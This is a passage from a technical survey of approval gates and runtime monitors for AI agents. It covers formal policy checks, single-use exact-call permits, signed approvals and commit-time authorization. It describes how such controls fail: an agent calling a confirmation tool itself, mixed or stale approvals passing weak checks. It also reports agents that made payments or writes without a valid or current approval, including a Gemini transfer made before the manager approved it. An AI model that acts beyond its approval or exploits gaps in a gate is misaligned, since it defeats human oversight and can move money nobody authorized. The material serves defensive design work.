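After(open(file = f1), True, close(file = f2), f1 == f2)
```

Agent-C allows `open` because a later `close` would satisfy the rule. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an event called `End_safe`, which excludes further calls, and runs the solver again. If the file is still open, no solution exists, and the run ends with `End_error` instead. Agent-C can report the open file, but it can't make the agent close it.

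The search for a continuation can also reveal conflicts between rules early. For example, if one rule requires the shop to send a receipt after every refund and another allows receipts only for order numbers 1000 and above, Agent-C would immediately block a refund for order 417 because no receipt could follow. A monitor that checked only past events would allow the refund and detect the problem later.

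After a refusal, Agent-C makes the model generate another call. With open models, it can roll the output back to the tool's name and continue from there, while with commercial models it has to request a whole new response. Agent-C is fail-closed with respect to the solver because it accepts a call only if the solver returns "satisfiable", and refuses it if the solver returns "unknown" or exceeds the two-minute time limit.

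On an earlier version of τ²-bench's retail and airline tasks, every run with Agent-C complied with the formal rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, 70% of airline tasks, and 24% of the 17 retail tasks with a malicious customer. The open model Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without a guard. The extra time includes generating new calls and any extra steps in the conversation, so the solver accounts for only part of it.

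Kamath and colleagues also report that Agent-C increased "utility", for example from 76.5% to 80.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in retail. Utility is the share of tasks that the agent completed while complying with the policy, so these figures are not comparable with LeanGuard's task success.

The Agent-C paper proves that if a trace complies with the specification before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C returns, and that every run ending in `End_safe` complies. These proofs are about the algorithm and are not machine-checked. They don't verify the solver, the program itself, or the functions that read the tools' state.

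The Agent-C experiments added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the customer's approval in the trace. If the agent can call this tool like any other, the unrestricted proposer can satisfy the rule by calling it before the refund, without asking anyone. To use Agent-C as an approval gate, the shop would need an approval event that only the reviewer's interface can create.

### Solving over recorded facts

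VIGIL, a monitor by Li and colleagues, uses Z3 for a simpler check. It converts the tool calls so far, including the pending one, into events with an action, named arguments, a status and an output. It then checks whether these recorded facts contradict each statement in the policy. It blocks the pending call if a prohibition or precondition is violated. If a later step could still meet a requirement, VIGIL waits until the run ends to check it.

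All the events in this formula are known, so the solver doesn't have to search for a possible future, and an ordinary evaluator could give the same answer. But the solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflict with the facts, which identifies the responsible call. If an agent paid three refunds and only one lacked an approval, VIGIL could identify that one.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds to process a recorded run. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds of that, and a language model took most of the rest to translate the written rules into VIGIL's policy language. These times are for one pass over a whole run, so they don't measure how long repeated checks before each tool call would take. A deployment could save time by storing the translated policies.

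Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 labelled runs. It detected 69 of the 72 runs that violated a policy and wrongly flagged eight of the 80 harmless ones. It missed some violations because they happened inside a script, and VIGIL can check only the call that started the script. The false alarms came from errors in translating the policy. In one case, a rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the translated version omitted "bulk", so the solver correctly applied the translated rule and flagged a change to a single event.

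The translation could be a particular problem for an approval gate. Before the first approval, a run may contain no `approve` event, so the vocabulary that VIGIL takes from the run may not cover the rule. Under VIGIL's formal semantics, the missing event makes the precondition false, so VIGIL would block the refund. But if the language model marks the whole rule as unsupported, VIGIL has no precondition to check, and the refund could go out. The shop could avoid this by translating the rule once, with all possible events in the vocabulary, and having a person review the result.

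VIGIL has also found violations outside benchmarks. In 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it raised 44 alerts, and Li and colleagues confirmed 34 of them. In one run, a skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or outdated. The version check didn't return the required result, but the agent used the program anyway. This violates precedence, as a refund without an approval would. The study replaced external programs with stand-ins that only logged the commands, so it shows which calls VIGIL would have blocked but doesn't test whether it can block a real payment.

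## Tying an approval to one exact action

LeanGuard allows a refund if its journal contains an unused confirmation that matches the call. The protection this gives the shop depends on what counts as a match. If the journal records only that a member of staff approved something at 10:42, it doesn't show which action they approved. An agent builds a refund in stages, from the customer's message to a plan to a tool call, and the arguments can change along the way. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a paper on high-risk actions by AI systems, notes that an approval may therefore cover an earlier version of the action than the one that runs.

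Exact-call approval rules this out because each approval covers one operation with one set of arguments and can be used only once. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The teacher approves an object that specifies what a general "approve" would leave open: the course, the quiz, the students, the opening and closing times, a fingerprint of the questions, and the precondition that nobody has attempted the quiz yet.

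Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, a preprint, defines a property called consent integrity, which has four conditions:

- The reviewer sees a description that a trusted component computed from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security.
- The agent can neither alter the display nor answer the prompt.
- No other action runs under the consent that the reviewer gave.

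The first three conditions concern what the reviewer sees, and the last ties the approval to the action. Weng adapted the property from digital signatures, where the requirement is "what you see is what you sign".

### From the proposal to the payment

When the agent proposes `refund(4417, 60)`, a gate with exact-call approval works as follows:

1. It converts the call into a canonical form, which is a single standard way of writing it.
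2. It stores this form under a new approval number and accepts no further changes to it.
3. It shows the reviewer the stored form.
4. It records her decision under the same number.
5. When the agent asks for the refund to go ahead, the gate marks the approval as spent.
6. It runs the stored call.

Now suppose that the reviewer approves the 60, but before the agent asks for the payment, it reads a second message in which the customer also wants 6 for postage. The agent submits a refund of 66. The result depends on what the approval names:

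| What the approval names | Result |
|---|---|
| The run | The shop pays 66 |
| The tool `refund` | The shop pays 66 |
| The tool and the order number | The shop pays 66 |
| The full call, which the gate compares with the new one | The gate refuses |
| The stored call, which the gate runs | The shop pays 60 |

Only the last two designs prevent a payment that nobody approved. If the gate compares the calls, the agent has to request a new approval for 66. If the gate runs the stored call, it ignores the new amount, and the agent can propose the other 6 separately. Running the stored call is easier to reason about because the agent sends only an approval number, so there is no comparison that could go wrong.

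Some gates can't store the final call, however. In a web browser, the page produces the outgoing request at the last moment. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) therefore record the recipient and the amount when the user approves, and compare them with the request as it leaves the browser. If either differs, the browser cancels the action and asks for approval again. Elsewhere, the paper also includes the kind of action and the target in the comparison. For the shop, checking only the recipient and the amount would be too weak, because an approval for order 4417 would also permit a refund of 60 to the same customer for order 5203.

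European payment law contains a similar rule. As *Approve What, Exactly?* summarizes it, the code that authorizes a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code, so a code for 60 could not authorize 66. But the rule is about people who make payments, not agents, and doesn't cover other arguments such as the order number.

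### The canonical form

A program can write the same refund in several ways. For example, `{"order": 4417, "amount": 60}` and `{"amount": 60.0, "order": 4417}` are different texts with the same meaning, and a gate that compared the texts would refuse the second after an approval of the first. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers, so both versions produce the same text. The shop has to settle the rest itself. It might write amounts in cents, fill in the currency if the agent left it out, and replace "original payment method" with a specific card:

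```
{"amount":6000,"currency":"EUR","destination":"card-8812","operation":"refund","order":4417}
```

If `canon(c)` is the canonical form of a call `c`, the gate needs this property:

`canon(c) = canon(c′) → c and c′ request the same action`

Calls with the same form must always request the same action, or one approval could cover two different refunds. It is also convenient if calls for the same action always have the same form, but a mismatch only causes an unnecessary refusal. Loosening the comparison to avoid such refusals can make different actions match. The comparison that Irshad and colleagues describe ignores spaces and capitalization in the recipient and compares amounts by their digits. Taken literally, this would treat 60.00 and 6000 as the same amount, so the rule is safe only if every amount has the same number of decimal places.

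The gate and the payment service must also interpret the call the same way. JSON text can contain the field `amount` twice, and some programs use the first value while others use the last. The gate avoids this problem if it reads the call once, writes the canonical form from the values it read, and sends that form to the payment service. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also requires the policy to classify every field of a call, and its gate rejects calls with unknown fields.

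Santos-Grueiro calls the canonical form an action manifest. His gate checks three kinds of authority: for the values of the protected fields, for the effect of any content that the tool interprets, such as a database command, and for making the call at all. All three must refer to the same manifest, so the agent can't combine permission for one call with permission for another. The gate then uses up a one-time capability in a ledger and receives a lease to run the call. The ledger handles concurrent requests as if they arrived one at a time, so two requests can't use the same capability. In 400 test runs, coding agents completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no call that ran without the required authority. The design assumes that the stored approvals are correct, so these runs don't test the human approval step.

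Instead of the whole form, many gates store a digest, a short fingerprint that a hash function such as SHA-256 computes from the text. This is practical for long content, such as the questions in the quiz example. In theory, two different calls could have the same digest, so a proof about such a gate must assume that nobody can find two that do. Agenra has a reference version in Python that compares digests and needs this assumption. Its Lean core, which normally checks the calls, doesn't need it because it compares the calls themselves.

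A canonical form fixes the agent's request, but not everything that results from it. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* points out that an unchanged call can have a different effect if the surrounding data has changed since the approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that because reviewers approve one call at a time, they may not notice that several acceptable calls add up to a forbidden workflow.

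### Showing the stored call to the reviewer

The approval should refer to what the reviewer saw, so the display has to come from the same data as the canonical form. In Irshad and colleagues' browser, trusted code reads the kind of action, destination site, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form that the browser is about to submit, rather than relying on the model's summary or the button's label. The browser shows these details in its own interface, where the web page can't change them, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button.

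This works well for a refund because each field has a clear meaning. A shell command is harder to explain. Weng's prototype decodes commands and marks any it can't explain as "uninspectable" instead of presenting them as harmless. It marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal command use this way, usually just because the program was not on its list of trusted tools. A longer list would reduce prompts but let more harmful commands run without one. On a separate collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary programs, the prototype let 10.0% pass without a prompt, all using trusted tools.

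The prototype stores a digest of the exact command, so it can still tie an approval to a command that it can't explain. In three trials, the command changed after approval, and the prototype refused it each time. Weng describes this as a demonstration that the check works, not as a measurement. The prototype also relies on a secure display and complete mediation but doesn't provide them.

### Agenra's exact-call theorem

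Shivakumar and colleagues state and prove the link between an approval and its call in Agenra, where each approval is a permit. A permit has its own identity and a "signature" (not a cryptographic one) that precisely describes the approved call by its operation, its arguments and their types, and the identities of the stored values that supplied those arguments.

The monitor keeps two sets. `Π` contains every permit issued during the task, and `U` contains the permits already spent. Both are empty at the start. `Π \ U` is the set of permits in `Π` that are not in `U`, in other words the ones the agent can still use. The sets change as follows:

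| Step | Condition | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Issue permit `p` | Trusted code issues it, and `p` is new | Add `p` to `Π` |
| Dispatch call `c` with permit `p` | `p ∈ Π \ U`, `sig(p) = sig(c)`, and all other rules allow `c` | Add `p` to `U`, then invoke the tool |
| Refuse a call | One of these conditions fails | None |
| The tool returns a result or fails | None | None |

A dispatch thus moves the permit from `Π \ U` to `U` before the tool runs. The theorem makes three claims about every dispatch of a call that needs approval:

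- The call passed all of the monitor's other rules.
- It spent a permit that was unused until then, matches its operation and arguments exactly, and was issued earlier in the same task.
- No other dispatch spends that permit, even if the tool fails.

The proof is by induction over the steps, using three statements:

1. Every permit in `Π` comes from an earlier issue step.
2. Every dispatch so far spent a matching permit, issued before that dispatch, and this permit is now in `U`.
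3. No two dispatches spent the same permit.

At the start there are no permits and no dispatches, so all three statements hold. Issuing a permit adds a new identity to `Π`, and no earlier dispatch can have spent it. When the monitor dispatches a call with permit `p`, the signature check ensures that `p` matches the call. Since `p` is in `Π`, it was issued earlier (statement 1). Since `p` is not in `U`, no earlier dispatch spent it (statement 2). The monitor then adds `p` to `U`, so all three statements still hold. Refusals, results and failures change neither set, and no step removes a permit from `U`. Every dispatch therefore has a matching, earlier permit, and each permit serves at most one dispatch, however long the run is. This is the numbered single-use formula from the chapter on formal properties.

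In the postage example, `Π \ U` contains one permit for 60, and the agent proposes 66. The signatures differ, so the monitor refuses the call before it checks any other rule. The permit stays unspent, so the agent can still use it for the 60. If a permit matches but another rule forbids the call, the monitor still refuses the call and the permit stays unspent. For example, if a policy allows only public data in outgoing mail, the agent can't send a confidential report even after a reviewer has approved that exact message.

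The theorem assumes that only trusted code issues permits, that stored values never change, that the monitor compares signatures exactly, that every protected call goes through it, and that steps happen one at a time. The last assumption rules out double payments caused by two simultaneous runs. Agenra enforces one-at-a-time execution with a lock, which it holds until it has processed the tool's result. Issuing an approval requires the same lock, so a new approval must wait while a tool is running.

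Lean has checked proofs about the permit operations in the running core, including a proof that the core spends a permit before the dispatch. The paper gives a written proof of the induction that combines these results with the rest of the system.

The theorem has no step for withdrawing an approval. The shop could add one that puts the permit into `U`. The induction would still work, because a withdrawal adds no dispatch and removes nothing from `U`.

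### Failed tools and repeated content

Like LeanGuard, Agenra marks an approval as used when it dispatches the call. If it waited for a successful result, the approval could remain usable after a payment had gone out, because the response might be lost or the program might crash before recording the use. Agenra never restores a used approval, even if the tool reports a failure.

The drawback is that a refund that actually failed needs a second approval, though the reviewer can check with the payment service before giving it. The opposite choice is reasonable where a mistake does little harm. Dyad, an open-source app builder whose message limits Shivakumar and colleagues examined, restores part of a user's free quota when a message fails. If it does this by mistake, the user gets one extra message.

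The theorem applies to the number of times the monitor dispatches the call, not the number of payments. If the refund tool itself repeats its request after a timeout, one dispatch could still lead to two payments.

In Agenra, an approval also doesn't carry over to a new copy of identical content. Suppose the agent looks up order 4417, uses the price of 60 from the result in a refund, and gets an approval. It then looks up the order again, receives 60 again, and proposes the same refund with the new result. The monitor blocks it, because every successful tool result gets a new identity and the permit refers to the old one. Likewise, if the agent regenerates the summary in Agenra's report-delivery example, the new copy needs a new approval even if every word is the same.

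The monitor matches identities because equal values can have different origins. An amount of 60 might come from the order database or from the customer's message, and a policy may allow only the first. Matching identities ties the approval to the value's origin as well as its content, and the monitor never has to check whether a copy is equivalent. The drawback is an extra prompt when nothing relevant has changed. A shop with simple refunds might prefer to match only the content and enforce rules about origin separately.

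Each approval needs its own identity, even when it is tied to the digest of an exact action. If a customer returns two broken mugs from one order at 60 each, both refunds have the same canonical form and the same digest. A gate that recorded only used digests would block the second refund, even with a new approval. If each approval has a separate identity, the gate can allow both refunds once each has been approved.

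### Signed approvals

In Agenra, an approval is a record inside the monitor, and the guarantee depends on the agent being unable to write to that record. A cryptographic signature lets the approval pass through systems the shop doesn't trust. The reviewer's phone holds a private key and uses it to sign the approval number and the digest of the canonical form. Before the payment service pays, it computes the digest of the call it is about to run and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If anyone has changed 60 to 66 on the way, the digests differ and the check fails.

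A demonstration at a meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards, works in a similar way. One component checks the policy and the user's consent and signs its decision, and the component that executes the action verifies the signature again. Any edit to the decision invalidates the signature. This signature shows that the first component approved the action, whereas a signature from the reviewer's own phone would show that her key was involved.

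Passkeys, which let people sign in to websites without a password, can provide such a signature. The website sends a challenge, and the device signs it. If the gate includes the digest in the challenge, anyone with the public key, such as an auditor or a bank, can check the signed approval later. A code based on a shared secret key doesn't give this kind of evidence. Anyone who can check the code can also create one, so the shop could have produced the approval itself.

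Checking signed permissions can be fast. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a design whose tokens carry an agent's identity and its restricted permissions, and took 0.049 milliseconds to verify.

A signature doesn't prevent replay, so the payment service still needs a record of used approvals, like Agenra's `U`. A signature also doesn't prove what the reviewer saw. A passkey device signs the challenge without displaying the refund, so the reviewer has to rely on what the web page shows her. Weng notes that hardware wallets and some banking devices avoid this problem by receiving the transaction details directly and showing them on their own trusted display.

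### Proofs about the approval protocol

A signed approval is a message, so a protocol prover such as Tamarin can analyze how the gate, the phone and the payment service exchange it. In the model, one rule might let the reviewer sign refund `x` under approval number `i`, which records the event `Approved(i, x)`. Another might let the payment service pay after it has checked the signature, which records `Paid(i, x)`. The property that ties the payment to the approval is then:

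```
All i x #t. Paid(i, x) @ #t
  ==> Ex #s. Approved(i, x) @ #s & #s < #t
```

`All` means "for all", `Ex` means "there exists", and `@ #t` gives the time of an event. The formula means that before every payment, the reviewer approved the same refund under the same number. Single use is a second property:

```
All i x y #s #t. Paid(i, x) @ #s & Paid(i, y) @ #t
  ==> #s = #t
```

Two payments with the same approval number must be the same event. Together, the two properties give what Lowe calls injective agreement.

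Tamarin can represent an unused approval as a fact that a rule consumes, much like a permit in `Π \ U`. If the payment rule reads the fact without consuming it, the second property fails, and Tamarin can produce a run with two payments on one approval. If the signed digest leaves out the amount, the first property fails, and the counterexample is a run in which the reviewer approves 60 and the service pays 66.

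Agenra's theorem allows the agent to propose any call but assumes that nobody can interfere with the monitor. A Tamarin proof also covers an attacker who controls the network, under the idealized treatment of cryptography described earlier. If the model records the event `Approved` when the phone signs, the proof shows only that the reviewer's key signed. To conclude that the reviewer herself agreed to the refund, the analyst has to add an assumption about what the screen showed.

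Tallam reports that Tamarin verified five security theorems against this kind of attacker for AITH, a protocol for delegating authority to agents. AITH allowed 79.5% of actions to run autonomously, blocked 14.4% and referred 6.1% to a person, so most actions ran on authority granted in advance rather than on approval of an exact call. *Approve What, Exactly?* applies Tamarin to approvals of single calls. Its proofs that tie the approval to the action hold under three stated hypotheses, and removing any one hypothesis makes some of the proofs fail.

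## Changes between approval and execution

On Monday, an employee approves a refund of 60 for order 4417. On Tuesday, she learns that a colleague has already sent the customer a new mug, so she withdraws the approval. On Wednesday, the agent resumes and requests the refund. A gate that checks only that the call matches the one she approved and that the approval is unused allows the refund, because both conditions hold.

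The withdrawal formula forbids this payment because it requires `¬revoke(i) S approve(i, x)` to hold at the position of `act(i, x)`. That condition is true on Monday but false on Wednesday, so a gate that evaluates it on Monday and reuses the stored result on Wednesday would wrongly allow the payment. The condition has to hold at the commit point, the last moment when the system can withhold the payment.

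### The gap between check and use

A change between approval and execution can cause a fault that security engineers call "time of check to time of use". In its classic form, a program checks a file, and another program replaces the file before the first one opens it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe their work as the first study of this problem in LLM agents. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, they reduced the vulnerabilities in executed runs from 12% to 8% by combining rewritten prompts, monitoring of outside state and fused tools.

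An approval gate lengthens the gap because people take time to answer. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, documents an approval step that saves the agent's state, pauses, and resumes after the decision. Santos-Grueiro (2026) found in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that version 1.4.4 does not reread the approval policy or any outside state when the tool runs.

He also collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, in which an agent product did something outside the scope of an approval. In 12 of them, nothing changed after the approval, but the approval did not cover the effect, for example because the dialog hid some arguments. In the other five, something did change, and the product still accepted the old approval. For example, the agent OpenClaw could run an approved `sh ./script.sh` even if the script had changed since the approval, so the same command could do something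 different. The collection shows that such failures occur in real products, but not how common they are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw.

Sometimes the agent discovers that the facts have changed. In a task from *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, a manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The agent, a Gemini model, then found evidence for a transfer of $51,800 and submitted a new request. Although it read that the request was still pending, it transferred the larger amount. The manager approved the $51,800 about three minutes later. The benchmark gave the run no credit because the approval had to come before the transfer. An auditor who only matched transfers with approvals, without checking their order, would miss the problem.

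An expiry time, like the ten-minute window in one of LeanGuard's policies, limits the delay between approval and execution but doesn't check whether the facts have changed. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examined automatic approvals in systems that adjust themselves as they run. Over the same delay, 5.3% to 48.4% of verdicts changed, depending on which of five simulated environments the system was in. A time limit that suits one environment could therefore be far too long for another. The percentages come from replayed simulations, so they don't measure how quickly a person's approval of a refund goes out of date.

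### Five conditions at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's preprint, first posted in July 2026, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the commit point, the system must have a complete justification for the effect. A justification is a bundle of signed claims, each from the service that owns the fact in question. It can cover five conditions:

| Condition | For the refund |
|---|---|
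| Live grant | Nobody has withdrawn the approval, and it hasn't expired |
| Current premises | The order is still at the version for which the approval was given |
| Finished dependencies | The warehouse has confirmed the return, if the refund depends on it |
| Binding to the exact effect | The claims are about 60 for order 4417, to this card |
| Open path | Nobody has cancelled the run that asks for the payment |

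Every policy must require the grant and the binding, and its author decides which of the other conditions apply. If `J(s)` is the claim that justification `J` contains for condition `s`, the rule is, in simplified form:

`allow(c) ⟺ ∃J ∀s: J(s) is authentic and holds now for c`

`∃J` means "there is a justification". A refund may have several justifications, for example if two managers approved it separately. If one manager withdraws approval, the other's approval can still support the payment. A gate that checked only the first justification the agent submitted would wrongly refuse the refund if that justification relied on the withdrawn approval.

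The order of `∃J` and `∀s` matters. With the two reversed, the rule would be:

`allow(c) ⟺ ∀s ∃J: J(s) is authentic and holds now for c`

Under this weaker rule, each condition can rely on a different justification. A program that keeps separate lists of approvals and facts, and checks only that each list contains a current entry, follows this rule and can permit an action that nobody approved.

### Approvals 3 and 4

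Santos-Grueiro's example is a change to a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 for the change when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the same change. Later, the issuer of approval 4 withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Is the grant live? | Is its ticket version current? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, given at version 7 | Yes | No |
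| Approval 4, given at version 8 | No | Yes |

The weaker rule allows the change because approval 3 is still in force and approval 4 is for the current version of the ticket. But the only person who considered that version has withdrawn her approval. Under the stronger rule, the system refuses the change because approval 3 is not for the current version and approval 4 is no longer in force.

Each claim carries the signed identifier of its justification, and the check detects such mixtures by requiring all the identifiers to match. The check relies on the services that issue the claims. If one of them reuses an identifier, or issues approval 3's grant together with a claim about version 8, the mixture passes the check.

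Santos-Grueiro reproduced the fault with a LangChain agent. The adapter rejected the mixed evidence but allowed the change once he removed the comparison of identifiers. He constructed these cases himself, and none of the 17 advisories involves pooled evidence. Still, a shop with separate tables for approvals and order versions could easily make this mistake.

### Facts that the policy leaves out

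A check at the commit point can detect only changes in the facts it reads. Shu (2026) tested this with a similar design in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. The gate issues a single-use token for the exact action and the state that justified it, including the policy, the approval and the approver's authority. Just before the action takes effect, the gate compares the token with the current state.

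In a simulation with 4,403 changes that should have invalidated an action, the full comparison blocked every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. Comparing only the action let through 61% of the invalid ones. Exact-call approval alone would have had the same weakness, because these changes often left the call itself the same.

On a broader set of 2,560 attacks by other researchers, the full comparison let through 25%. Most of those changed something it did not cover, such as where a piece of data came from. It therefore scored perfectly in the simulation because the simulated changes were to facts it compares. Shu also reports a 44.5% failure rate on this set for a reimplementation of a mechanism he calls "CommitGuard". Santos-Grueiro responds that this version of his design used a different policy and final check, so the figure is weak evidence of how his own performs.

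Covering too many facts is also a problem, because harmless changes can then invalidate the approval. If an approval depends on the version of the whole order record, correcting a spelling in the delivery address invalidates it. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, claims limited to the facts relevant to the action allowed all nine harmless cases to proceed, whereas counters for the whole service caused refusals.

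### Checking and paying in one step

Suppose the gate checks all five conditions on Wednesday at 10:00:00.000 and pays 50 milliseconds later. The withdrawal can still arrive in between. Repeating the check makes the interval shorter without removing it, so the check and the payment must form one indivisible step. In a database, the shop could write it as a transaction:

```
begin
  stop unless approval 17 is live, unused and covers refund(4417, 60)
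  stop unless order 4417 is still at version 7
  mark approval 17 as used
  record the payment
commit
```

The database runs the transaction as if nothing else happened during it. A withdrawal of approval therefore takes effect either before the transaction, which then stops, or after it, when the payment has already gone through.

Santos-Grueiro's monitor, CommitGate, first runs a check outside the transaction. This check can explain a refusal and avoids a pointless request, but a positive result is provisional. The service that applies the change, which he calls the sink, decides again under its own lock. In a test with three services, rechecking the resource shortly before the write still let through nine of 12 unauthorized changes, including all three in which the facts changed after the check. Performing the check and the write as one indivisible step let through none and allowed all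 12 legitimate changes.

### Reservations between two services

The transaction works if one database holds both the approvals and the payments. If the shop keeps approvals in its help desk and an outside company makes the payments, neither system can lock the other's records.

In this case, Santos-Grueiro uses a signed permission called a reservation. Shortly before the payment, the help desk checks the justification and issues the reservation, which specifies the grant, the policy version, the exact refund, the order version, an expiry time and a single-use number. The payment service checks the reservation against its own records and uses it up in the same transaction as the payment.

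He compared this with simpler methods in 300 runs in which an agent changed a ticket and a separate service held the approval. Each combination in the table had the same outcome in all 15 runs:

| Method | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after the last check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Change applied | Change applied |
| Service checks the ticket version | Change applied | Change applied |
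| Agent's program rereads both services | Refused | Change applied |
| Separate recheck before the write | Refused | Change applied |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

The version check fails in both cases because withdrawing an approval does not change the ticket. In the last row, the withdrawal always came before the help desk's counterpart issued the reservation. If the withdrawal comes later, the reservation remains valid until it expires. In one small test, the service issued a reservation at tick 10 that was set to expire at tick 12. After a withdrawal at tick 11, the reservation still worked at tick 12 and failed at tick 13.

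So a reservation does not satisfy the withdrawal formula exactly. It satisfies a weaker pair:

`G(act(i, x) → O reserve(i, x))`

`G(reserve(i, x) → (¬revoke(i) S approve(i, x)))`

It also limits the time between the reservation and the payment. If a reservation lasts `τ` and each service's clock is within `ε` of the true time, the payment happens at most `τ + 2ε` after the reservation, because one clock may be fast and the other slow. For a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to five milliseconds, the limit is 1.01 seconds. A withdrawal made before the reservation prevents it, so only a withdrawal in the last 1.01 seconds before the payment can come too late. A shop that can't accept this needs cancellable reservations or a protocol in which both services commit together.

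*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a similar right to execute, which can be used only once and becomes invalid if the target, the value or the starting state has changed. The system marks the right as used before the first irreversible step, so a retry or a competing process can't use it again.

### What Lean proves

Santos-Grueiro modelled the rule in Lean, with an environment that can withdraw grants, change versions or cancel runs between any two steps. The main theorem is that if all changes go through the sink and each commit is a single step, a complete justification holds at the moment of every commit. If the issuers are also honest, identifiers are unique and the policy requires a claim about the version, then every committed change had a live grant given at the current version. This excludes the mixture of approvals 3 and 4.

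A separate theorem proves that a reservation works only for the effect it names, that nobody can use it twice, and that the time limit `τ + 2ε` holds.

Twenty of the 139 theorems are counterexamples that show why the assumptions are necessary. In one, the system applies an earlier decision after a withdrawal, and in another, a write bypasses the sink. A policy that omits a relevant fact also permits a forbidden change, even if the check is indivisible.

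The proofs cover the model, not the Python services used in the experiments. They leave out crashes, policy changes and the cryptography. Neither of the two prototypes with separate services meets the assumptions for the result about versions. In one, the claim specifies the version that the agent saw, which matches the approved version only because the experiment was set up that way.

### Refused writes in LangChain

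Santos-Grueiro then tested what happens when the facts change while a LangChain agent waits for approval. Five models each worked on five ticket tasks, and a script changed something between the model's request and its execution. Without protection, the agents carried out all 28 writes they had requested approval for, although none was still authorized. The model could not have prevented this, because it had no turn between the change and the write. In matching runs with the adapter and a checking sink, the system refused all 28.

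In a larger set of runs, the agents attempted 131 writes. The protected system applied the 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69. Because each approval was tied to the whole ticket, 16 of the refusals followed a change to a field that the agent had not read.

In one case without outside interference, all five models requested two writes to the same ticket in one message, and the reviewer approved both at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the approval of the second. LangChain carried out both writes, while the protected system refused the second. The usefulness of this refusal is debatable, since the reviewer approved the two writes together. If two refunds for one order are legitimate, the shop could ask for approval of both as a single action.

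### Whether models notice a change

A model that noticed the withdrawal might stop by itself. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with a system prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The model received no signal, or a factual notice, or had a tool with which it could ask for the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task through an unauthorized change when the service did not check:

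| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused many requests under cybersecurity rules, so its results come from a selected subset of the tasks.

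Some of the failures without a signal were unavoidable because the agent's tools could not show that an approval had been withdrawn. In 14 other cases, the agent could have seen the change by checking again, but GPT completed the action without authority in eight of them and Gemma in 13. A status tool helped GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but most of the other models rarely used it.

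A notice works much better, but it can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorized completions with a notice, the model had sent the write together with the preparatory call, before any notice could reach it. The owner can also withdraw an approval after the model last checks it, so the service has to check the approval whether or not there is a notice.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss these failures. On three retail tasks from τ-bench, a predecessor of τ²-bench, four of the five models still made the change every time after approval was withdrawn just before the write. The official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

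### What the check costs

CommitGate's early check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than a simpler program that enforced the same policy. This difference is the time added by its evidence format, not the full time added by having a check. The complete path, with a reservation and two database services, took around 47 to 57 milliseconds at the median. Both figures are negligible compared with the time a person needs to approve a refund.

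When 16 processes tried to change the same ticket at the same time, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the version had changed. On separate tickets, nearly all succeeded if the reservations lasted long enough. When reservations lasted only 100 milliseconds and the client program was slow, almost all expired before use. Longer reservations avoid this problem but also leave more time for an approval to take effect after it has been withdrawn. Refunds usually concern different orders, so a shop could let reservations last about a second and expect few conflicts.

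### Reusing an earlier approval

The guarded-commit design of Bindschaedler and colleagues also checks an approval immediately before the effect, but it puts more weight on what the reviewer saw and on whether the system may reuse her decision. Its adapter, which alone holds the credential for the action, requires four conditions:

`commit ⟺ coverage ∧ pinned policy and ledger ∧ same artifact ∧ valid reuse`

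Coverage means the path taken passed through the required human gate. Pinning ties the decision to the policy version and the ledger (the log of decisions and evidence) as they stood when the reviewer decided. An auditor can then reconstruct the basis for the decision even if the shop later changes its rules. But an adapter that read only the pinned part of the ledger would miss a withdrawal recorded on Tuesday, so the shop would also need to check for later withdrawals.

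For the third condition, the system compares a digest of the reviewed content (the artifact) with the content about to take effect. The last condition applies when an earlier decision or an automatic rule replaces a new review. The system may reuse a decision only if the relevant context is the same and the original reviewer's credentials are still sufficient, and it must record the reuse separately. For code changes, the context includes the repository, the policy version, the change itself and the results of automated tests.

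Reusing a decision for refunds would undermine the single-use rule, because one human decision could lead to several payments. In the terms used earlier, a reused decision is `auto(x)` and not `person(x)`.

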